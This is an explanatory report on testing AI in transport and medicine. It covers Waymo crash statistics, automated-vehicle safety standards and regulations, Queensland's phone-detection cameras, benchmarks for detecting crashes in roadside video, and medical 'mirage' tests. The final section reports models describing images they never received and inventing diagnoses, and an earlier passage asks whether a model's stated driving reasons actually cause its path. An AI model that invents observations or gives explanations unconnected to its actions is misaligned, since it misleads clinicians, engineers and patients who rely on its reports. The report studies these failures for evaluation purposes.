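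The study also used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. If a model is right about 60% of single pictures and its errors are unrelated, it should get both pictures right in 36% of pairs. Almost all the models scored below the figure calculated this way from their own single-picture accuracy. This could happen if a model gives the same answer to both pictures when the correct actions differ. With only 60 pairs, though, the shortfall was statistically convincing for just a few small models.

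Models such as Alpamayo output a path and state reasons for it, but the path may not follow from those reasons. If a model outputs "slowing for a cyclist" and a path that slows the car, the words may have influenced the path, or the model may have produced both from the same visual information. The words could also be a plausible explanation that had no effect on the driving. Checking that the words and the path agree doesn't show which of these happened.

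Scores on driving questions can't settle this, because a model may use the picture differently when it plans a path than when it answers questions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models that output paths. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) comes closer to driving by testing predicted paths with corrupted sensor data and corrupted instructions. But a path can stay safe under those conditions even if it doesn't follow from the model's stated reasons.

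Researchers could test which possibility is right by changing the words and the picture independently. For example, they could keep the cyclist in the picture, replace the stated reason with "the road is clear", and see whether the car still slows. If it does, the path doesn't depend on the words, and an engineer who reads them after a crash may learn little about the cause. If the car speeds up, the words control the path, and an invented description of the road could cause a collision.

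## How much evidence an automated vehicle must supply

A model's score on driving questions is a poor predictor of how often a car will crash. Crash records from road driving are a more direct measure, but serious crashes are so rare that a company needs an enormous number of miles to show that its cars seldom have them. Most rules on automated vehicles therefore require a documented process or argument instead of a crash rate.

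### What a clean record can prove

Suppose every car in a fleet has the same small probability, p, of a fatal crash in each mile. The fleet's chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If the fleet achieves this, statisticians by convention rule out any value of p that would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. The cut-off is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the fatal crash rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile.

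*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, examined how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the equivalent requirement is only about 4 million miles without an injury.

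Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that automated vehicles were probably no worse than human drivers. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with its square root, so a precise estimate of the death rate requires many deaths. Researchers would need about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, and about 140 billion miles to estimate it to within 5%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

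The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who states this assumption and still thinks the RAND conclusion is right. The assumption often fails because companies keep changing their software. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets a major update every six weeks, each version completes 24 million miles. Driving that distance with no deaths rules out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. Miles on earlier versions are still evidence, but someone has to argue that the update didn't introduce a new fault. After one such update, Waymo's cars began setting off early when stopped for school buses.

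### Rare failures in a large fleet

A failure too rare to find in testing can happen many times a year once a company has thousands of cars. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. At that rate they would cover 104 million miles a year, and a failure that occurs once in ten million miles would happen about ten times. Waymo has since passed four million miles a week, at which the same failure would happen more than 20 times a year.

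A failure that occurs once every ten million miles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a one-million-mile test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure is no more frequent than that, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without seeing it.

A failure that is rare per mile may still be common in the situation that triggers it. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles and wrongly drives past one bus in 100. The car fails this way only once every ten million miles, but children getting off a bus face a 1% chance of a violation each time such a car approaches.

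### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the strongest published record of the companies discussed here. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes they had, regardless of who was at fault, with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

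| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own crash counts. The benchmark is also uncertain, but the reductions are so large that this uncertainty is unlikely to reverse the result.

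The benchmark comes from police crash reports and state mileage figures. Waymo adjusts it to reflect where in each city its cars drive, since some areas have much higher crash rates than others. Both rates must also use the same unit. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's own rate counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to the benchmark look about 1.7 times as high as it should.

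Waymo raises the human rate of crashes with any injury to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The 95% reduction for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only three Waymo crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if it can obtain a police report confirming the severity. Three more crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

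The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so it provides no evidence about the closed-lane incidents. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. An insurance study partly addresses the point about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The study is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

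Outside critics accept that Waymo's safety record is good but question how much can be concluded from it. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Outsiders can check much of Waymo's work, because the company publishes its mileage and crash lists and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, although in papers written largely by its own staff.

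Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically convincing result. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and the national death rate is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, such as pulling over with a person trapped under the car.

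### How a good average can hide a specific failure

Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers overall and still have a serious fault in recognising one kind of situation. This is partly because crash comparisons exclude violations that don't lead to a crash. When Waymo recalled its software over violations involving school buses, it knew of no collisions, so those violations had no effect on its crash comparison.

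Even if a fault injured people, it would barely change the average injury-crash rate. Suppose a recognition failure caused one extra injury crash every 50 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that would add about five crashes to the 183, and the reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%. The confidence interval is several percentage points wide, so nobody could detect the fault from the total.

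Breaking the results down by crash type helps somewhat. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Police databases rarely classify crashes in much more detail than this, and they don't record how many miles people drive near stopped school buses or cones.

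A good average safety record also doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed, because fixing the school bus software doesn't require giving up the other benefits.

### Numbers, processes and arguments

A rule can set a number, such as the speed from which a car must be able to stop for a pedestrian. It can require a process, such as searching for hazards and recording how the company dealt with them. Or it can require a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe.

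| Rule | What it mainly sets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A process | The company, or an assessor it hires |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A process and an argument | The company, or an assessor it hires |
| UL 4600 | An argument | An assessor independent of the developers |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A process and an argument | A government approval authority, before sale |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | A process and an argument | Depends on the country |
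| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A general standard of driving | The government, before authorisation |
| US federal safety standards | Numbers, but none for automated driving as such | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA can test later |
| US defect law | A ban on unreasonable risk | NHTSA, usually after problems appear |

The first three are voluntary industry standards, though a regulator or customer can ask a company to follow them.

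### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The main standard in traditional car safety engineering, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a short circuit that disables the brakes. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, either because the design isn't good enough for a situation, as when fog blocks the view of a working camera, or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers call protection from these hazards the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

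Under the standard, engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual object, that could cause a design weakness to produce dangerous behaviour. They reduce the risk by improving the sensors or software, narrowing the operational design domain, or warning the driver. Tesla's engineers, for example, could treat glare as a triggering condition and late detection of degradation as the weakness.

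ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Passing stopped school buses was an unknown hazard until Waymo or someone else noticed it. Developers can test known hazards directly, but they can find unknown ones only through varied driving, simulation and monitoring after release. Under the standard, the company chooses and justifies its own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians.

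ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, so checking its code won't reveal what it has failed to learn. The specification therefore covers the whole life of an AI component, including its training data, tests and performance on the road. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might specify how many pictures of people pushing bicycles at night the training data must include, and then test the detector on separate pictures of the same kind. The company assembles the results into an argument that the component is safe enough for its job. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

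### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, a company might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses. To support this, it could argue that the cars detect the buses, recognise their signals and give those signals priority, citing separate tests of each step. If a remote assistant can override the software's reading of the signals, the case also has to cover the assistant's mistakes.

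The standard lists many topics that the case must address, so an inconvenient one is harder to leave out. It also calls for measurements after release that could show a claim to be false. For the school bus claim, an obvious measurement is the number of times a car passes a bus whose signals are on. One violation would require the company to revisit its argument, however good its overall crash record was.

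A safety case can be wrong even if it is long and well organised. The people who write it usually want the product to pass, and they can't address hazards that nobody has imagined. Independent assessors reduce this bias if they understand the technology and have access to the evidence. Monitoring after release is the main protection against unforeseen hazards.

### The UN regulations of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The two regulations have largely the same technical content. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU's members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, as Inside Global Tech's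 *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month.

The rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above, so they don't cover a Level 2 system such as Tesla's FSD. Their requirements for perception are very general. The draft text stated that a system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It specified no detection distance, maximum error rate or particular sensor. A company may therefore rely on cameras alone if it can show that this is safe. The company must also describe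 the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, which gives an assessor grounds to ask how the car behaves in fog.

In place of fixed tests, the rules [rely mainly on] a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes this as a deliberate choice over strict pass/fail criteria. Companies must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and show that their simulations are realistic enough to trust. Cars must also record safety data that investigators can retrieve.

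An automated vehicle has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats this standard as a general concept and leaves each company to explain how it applies the standard. The company might compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver's reactions, or check whether the car behaves as a good driver would. The guidance does not rank one approach above the other. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two companies could meet the same standard with different levels of safety.

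Much therefore depends on the people who review the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority reviews it before the car goes on sale. Other participating countries recognise that approval, so one lenient authority could allow a weak system onto roads in many countries. Besides tests, the European Union already requires documents showing that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, so its authorities have some experience of reviewing such documents.

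The regulators are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs lists several papers from an October 2026 meeting, including a British one on requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or trace after a crash. Another British paper was about how a car should perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive.

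At the same meeting, the European Commission presented research on using near misses as an early warning, since they are much more common than crashes. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, one measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as riskier than random normal driving about 88% of the time. Measures like this could shorten the wait for evidence, but they won't catch every fault, such as driving past a stop arm on an empty road, because the car isn't close to any other vehicle.

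The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but described them as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

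The British standard is higher than the average driver's, because a careful and competent driver isn't drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in some of its simulations, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. So an 82% reduction relative to average drivers is encouraging but doesn't show whether a car meets the British standard.

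The standard can also apply to a single act. A careful and competent driver stops for a school bus and stays stopped, so a car that sets off early fails to meet it even if nobody gets hurt. Britain supported allowing assessments based on behaviour, as well as comparisons with a reference driver, in a May 2026 proposal for the UN guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

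### US self-certification and recalls

American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes. This works well for things an inspector can measure. For example, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking sets speeds at which a car must avoid a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in darkness. No such standard covers automated driving as a whole. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards apply to automated vehicles, but mainly to find where they conflict with unusual designs.

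The UN rules won't automatically fill this gap. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of the global text to adopt and can give notice that it is unable to adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

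NHTSA's strongest tool is its power over defects, which lets it investigate a car that meets every federal standard and seek a recall if the car poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It doesn't have to show that the car is worse than a human driver, so it can act on a specific fault even if the car's average safety record is good. But NHTSA usually acts only after something has gone wrong on a public road.

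The agency finds such faults partly through the crash reports it requires from companies. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew these requirements for three years in a reduced form, which it said would focus on information critical to safety. Small changes to the form can affect what outsiders can check. When the agency dropped the zip code in June 2025, researchers lost a simple way to match crashes to neighbourhoods until it restored the field that September. The reports also cover only crashes, so NHTSA needs other sources, such as school districts and local television stations, to learn that a car has driven past a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

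## Traffic cameras that look for phones and seat belts

The Australian state of Queensland uses AI cameras to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seat belt. The programme depends heavily on human reviewers, because very few of the photographs flagged by its software lead to a fine.

### From photograph to fine

The Queensland Audit Office examined the programme in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). A private company owns and runs the cameras and the AI under a contract with the Department of Transport and Main Roads. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* names the supplier as Acusensus and dates the first deployment to July 2021.

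The software filters out photographs that are unlikely to show an offence. A company employee then checks the rest, with irrelevant details cropped out to protect people's privacy. If the employee sees a possible offence, the photograph goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review it and decide whether to issue a fine. Drivers can contest the fine in court.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
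|---|---:|---:|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by company staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The first row doesn't count vehicles, because the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seat belt.

Company staff rejected about 19 out of 20 flags, and only about 4% of flags led to a fine. This doesn't necessarily mean that the software is bad, because a low threshold for flagging is reasonable if people can weed out the extra false alarms. The audit office describes the large number of reviews as a way to check more of the AI's results while its accuracy improves. Some of the rejected photographs may also show real offences, but not clearly enough to justify a fine.

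### Rare offences and false alarms

Even accurate software will raise mostly false alarms if offences are rare enough. Suppose a million drivers pass a camera and 0.3% of them are committing an offence. If the software detects 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent drivers, it will flag 2,850 offenders and 4,985 innocent drivers.

| | Offending | Not offending | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
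| Flagged | 2,850 | 4,985 | 7,835 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 992,015 | 992,165 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 2,850 out of 7,835, or about 36%. The software classifies 99.5% of all drivers correctly, but nearly two-thirds of those it flags have done nothing wrong. Innocent drivers outnumber offenders by more than 300 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

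The share of correct alarms also depends on how many drivers offend. If the cameras deter people and the share of offenders falls to 0.1%, the same software will flag 950 offenders and 4,995 innocent drivers, so only 16% of its alarms will be correct. A programme that deters offenders therefore needs better reviewers or better software to keep the same share of its fines correct.

### What the reviewers have to achieve

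In the example, 64% of fines would be wrong if nobody checked the photographs. For 99% of fines to be correct, reviewers would have to reject 99.4% of the 4,985 false alarms, letting through no more than about 29, even if they approved every real offence. If they rejected 95%, they would let through 249, and about 8% of fines would be wrong.

A second reviewer can prevent many wrongful fines. If both reviewers must agree before a fine goes out, and each independently misses 5% of the false alarms, only about 12 innocent drivers will be fined. But the reviewers look at the same photograph, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If 50 of the photographs show a hand positioned exactly as if it were holding a phone, both reviewers may approve most of them.

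The two groups of reviewers in Queensland also see different mixtures of photographs. Company staff reject most of what they see, so their most likely mistake is to dismiss a real offence. The Revenue Office approves five out of six photographs, which could encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. A reviewer's quick answer can turn a mistake into an action, as happened when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

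An agency could measure how often reviewers wrongly approve flagged photographs by mixing in photographs of drivers known to be holding nothing. A reviewer who approves one of these has either misread it or relied on the earlier flag.

### What the auditor found

The transport department audits the AI every week to check that its results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. It also reviews performance targets with the company every quarter. The audit office published no figures from these checks, so the public doesn't know how often the software or the reviewers are wrong.

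The auditor mainly criticized the department for not carrying out a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy has required since September 2024. The cameras were in use before then, and the department had already assessed privacy and some related risks. It agreed to complete the full assessment by the end of 2025.

The written report called the programme's oversight arrangements "well positioned" to manage ethical risks, although the department had not confirmed that they were effective. According to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Auditor-General Rachel Vagg was more critical a month later, telling a committee that the department had not established adequate governance arrangements over the system. She also called keeping people in the loop an important control and said staff need training to check the inputs and outputs of such systems.

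### Offences that nobody sees

In 2024 Queensland's software filtered out about 205.7 million assessments before human review. If a driver in one of those photographs was holding a phone, nobody would normally find out, because that driver, unlike one who is wrongly fined, has no good reason to complain.

The number of fines doesn't measure how many offences the software misses. Suppose all 114,000 fines were correct and reviewers approved every real offence they saw. The table of results would be the same whether the software had a sensitivity of 95% and missed about 6,000 offences, or had a sensitivity of 70% and missed about 49,000.

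Checking a random sample of the discarded photographs would help, but the sample would have to be very large. If the software missed 49,000 offences, a reviewer would find about one in every 4,200 discarded assessments. If it missed 6,000, the reviewer would find about one in every 34,000, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The agency could get an answer sooner by concentrating on photographs that scored just below the threshold, or by having staff drive past the cameras on a closed road while holding phones. Neither method gives a complete estimate, because the first could miss real offences that the software scored very low, and the staged photographs in the second may be easier for the software than real ones.

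### A scratched head and an ice pack

In October 2023 a Dutch police camera photographed Tim Hansen driving with one hand raised to the side of his head. The next month he received a €380 fine plus a €9 administrative fee, according to a translation of his blog post in the AI Incident Database. Hansen said he had only been scratching his head. According to the database's *Man Fined $400 for Scratching His Head While Driving* (2024), a closer look at the photograph shows that his hand is empty, though at first glance he appears to be on the phone.

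Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024) quotes Hansen, who works with AI, explaining the error as a false positive. The camera system, Monocam, had detected his hand and head but wrongly classified him as holding a phone. A raised hand beside the ear is good evidence of a phone call, so software trained on photographs of people making calls could learn to rely on the posture and give too little weight to whether a phone is visible.

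The human reviewer should have caught this, because the photograph contained enough information to clear him. Slashdot's *AI Expert Falsely Fined By Automated AI System* blames the human reviewers as well as the software. It is unclear whether the reviewer looked too briefly or was misled by the same posture. It is also unclear whether the authorities cancelled the fine.

A similar case followed in July 2025, when a woman in 's-Hertogenbosch discovered a fine of about $500 for holding a phone. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reported that she had been holding an ice pack to her face after having a wisdom tooth removed. The fine was in her boyfriend's name because she had borrowed his car. This photograph is harder to judge than Hansen's because the woman was holding an object.

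Queensland's several layers of review have also let a wrongful fine through. In *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?*, Mulach describes a driver who was fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap when it was mounted on the windscreen. The authorities withdrew the fine after Mulach's news outlet investigated. These three cases show that wrongful fines get past human reviewers, but not how often, because many people may pay a fine without asking to see the photograph.

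### Finding crashes on roadside video

Queensland's software looks for two specific offences, but researchers are testing whether vision-language models can handle broader tasks, such as detecting and describing a crash filmed by an ordinary roadside camera. There is demand for such tools. *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which 85% of US freeway agencies used closed-circuit television to detect incidents. Many of those cameras turn and zoom, which makes automated analysis harder.

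A 2026 competition called ACCIDENT used 2,027 real clips of crashes from roadside cameras. Entrants had to identify when each crash happened, where in the picture it happened, and which of five types it was. They could not train their systems on real crash footage. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

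*Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (Tatematsu and Takahashi, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.571, compared with 0.358 for the organisers' best baseline. The system first scans the whole clip, then looks more closely around the likely time of the crash, and finally locates it in a single frame. Adding that last step to a simple one-question system raised its score from 0.42 to 0.52.

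*Two-Pass Zero-Shot Temporal-Spatial Grounding of Rare Traffic Events in Surveillance Video* (Huang, 2026) used a similar approach and scored 0.539 under slightly different scoring rules, compared with 0.843 for people. In the first pass, the model placed the crash 1.55 seconds too late on average because it tended to pick the wreckage instead of the impact. The full system also had great trouble with some crash types, correctly labelling only 4% of head-on collisions and mistaking most of the rest for side impacts.

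One reason is that the impact is so short. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026) puts it at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds in a 30-second clip. At four frames a second, a model gets one frame every 250 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond impact has a 60% chance of falling between frames. However, Tatematsu and Takahashi's score fell slightly when they raised the rate from four frames a second to ten, so adding frames isn't a simple fix.

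A larger limitation is that every clip in the competition contains a crash. Huang's prompt stated this and asked when the crash happened. In the second pass, the model could answer that it saw no collision, but the program then used the time from the first pass. The score therefore doesn't measure false alarms. Huang recommends that a separate detector or a person first confirm that a crash occurred.

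*Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell crashes from ordinary traffic in simulated roadside camera images. The best model overall, Pixtral, detected 83% of the crashes, and its published scores imply that about 62% of its alarms were correct. With more detailed prompts, 90% of Gemini 1.5's alarms were correct, but it missed more crashes.

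These percentages would be much worse on a real road network, where crashes are far rarer than in a test set. Suppose an agency has 300 cameras and a model checks each one every minute, making 432,000 checks a day. If ten crashes occur in view and the model catches eight, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would also produce about 2,160 false alarms, one every 40 seconds. To keep false alarms to ten a day, the model could raise only one in about 43,000 checks. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, because wreckage usually stays in place for minutes and a passing shadow does not. It would help less with a permanent feature that the model repeatedly mistakes for a crash.

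### Who was in the crash?

A dispatcher also needs to know who was involved in the crash. For *CrashSight*, Gan, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 250 roadside videos and tested small open models on a fifth of the videos. The best model without extra training answered 68.7% correctly. Training on other CrashSight videos raised another model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 62.9% to 76.4%. Human experts scored 94.7%.

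The trained model did worst on questions about who was involved, scoring 63.2% compared with the experts' 94.7%. Gan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to visual perception, because the model received few frames at low resolution and the training did not change the part that processes images. A pedestrian far from the camera may be only a few pixels tall.

Training had a much larger effect on questions with false premises or no answer in the video, such as whether a driver had been drinking. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on these rose from 73.3% to 97.8%. This is useful if the model has learned to abstain when the evidence is missing. But it may partly have learned to recognise the kind of question whose answer is "cannot be determined", which would not help when fog makes an ordinary question unanswerable. Asking the ordinary questions with the video blanked out would help to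 distinguish these two possibilities.

Some road operators are already using such models. According to *ExpressMind* (2026), the system that manages expressways in Shandong, China, includes a model of that name. Its developers have also built an incident platform that saves ten seconds of video when the model detects an incident and writes a report with a response plan. A controller can check the report against the video.

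### Fines, ambulances and trains

Software like this could help decide whether to issue a fine, send an ambulance or stop a train, and each use has different requirements.

| Decision | False alarm | Missed case | Time to check | If the picture is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a fine | An innocent person pays | An offender escapes | Days | Issue no fine |
| Send an ambulance | A crew is unavailable elsewhere | An injured person waits | Seconds to minutes | Have a person look at once |
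| Stop a train | Passengers are delayed | People may die | Often only seconds | Treat the track as blocked |

A fine needs strong evidence about a particular person, so the authorities should accept missing many offences to avoid punishing the innocent. Before sending an ambulance, a controller can look at the live camera, and phone calls may confirm the crash. An error of 1.55 seconds in the time of impact hardly matters to that decision, although it could matter to an insurer working out who was at fault. Mistaking a motorcyclist for a car could matter a great deal, because the rider is more likely to need urgent care.

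Trains leave much less time for a person to check an alarm. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and slowing at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop, and each second spent checking an alarm adds another 28 metres. Yan and Bengtsson (2026) explain in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a detector at a crossing must react quickly in all weather. It should detect people, vehicles and fallen rocks but ignore newspapers, cardboard boxes and falling snow.

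Camera-based AI trained to recognise certain kinds of object can't detect kinds that weren't labelled in its training data, and a single camera may mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Radar works better in bad weather but may merge two nearby objects into one. That would be a serious flaw in a system that has to identify which person in a car is holding a phone, but it matters little at a level crossing, where the train has to stop whether there are one or two people on the track.

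Vision-language models may be more useful at rail crossings for work that isn't urgent. In *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis*, Goulart, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to sort Californian crossings into high and low risk from street-level photographs and past accident reports. It scored 0.757 out of 1 on a measure that gives both groups equal weight. The target was the risk score from an official US formula that only estimates where accidents will happen, so the result shows how well the model reproduces those estimates. An inspector can visit a crossing before money is spent on it, but a dangerous crossing that the model ranks as low risk may wait years for a visit.

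## Medical questions answered with no image supplied

A vision-language model may describe a scan that a doctor asks about even if it never received the scan. In March 2026 a team at Stanford University named this behaviour a mirage and measured how often leading models produced one. When the team removed the images from standard medical tests, the models could still answer many of the questions. Similarly, several models in Xie and colleagues' study could answer driving questions with only a black picture.

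In a mirage, a model describes an image it was never given. This differs from what researchers usually call a hallucination, such as describing a white cat in a photograph as black.

### Phantom-0

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. The Stanford team sent each question on its own, with no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then checked every response for a mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that contained neither.

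With no image supplied, the models answered as if they had seen one more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what type of tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified the tissue.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction, raised the mirage rate for nearly all of them. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than in the programming interfaces that other software uses, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' rates to a similar level.

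The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. The diagnoses it invented leaned towards serious conditions, including some that could trigger urgent follow-up. This result is for one model, and the prompt stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which makes "healthy" a less natural answer.

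An invented normal result could do more harm than an invented disease because it may never be checked. If a model invents a stroke, somebody will probably open the scan before treating the patient. GPT-5 invented a normal result in one Phantom-0 response, writing a full chest X-ray report that ended "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected".

### When an upload fails

An image can go missing because an upload fails, or because a program that passes requests between several AI models drops the attachment. Whoever reads the answer may be unable to tell that the image was missing. Suppose a hospital's software sends 100,000 scans a year to a model and loses one in 1,000. If the model produces a mirage for 60% of the lost scans, the hospital will receive 60 reports on scans that the model never processed.

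Software can prevent the simplest cases by checking that a file is attached before it sends the question. The check needs almost no resources and works regardless of how the model behaves. It won't catch a completely black image or another patient's scan, because both are valid files.

The required answer format can also affect whether a model invents an answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed the images from questions about charts and measured whether its models still tried to answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely to invent answers than earlier models. OpenAI found that this was partly due to prompts with strict rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to report that the image is missing. Hospital software often needs a fixed format to store the answer. Developers could reduce this problem by permitting "no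 usable image" as an answer.

### The mirage score

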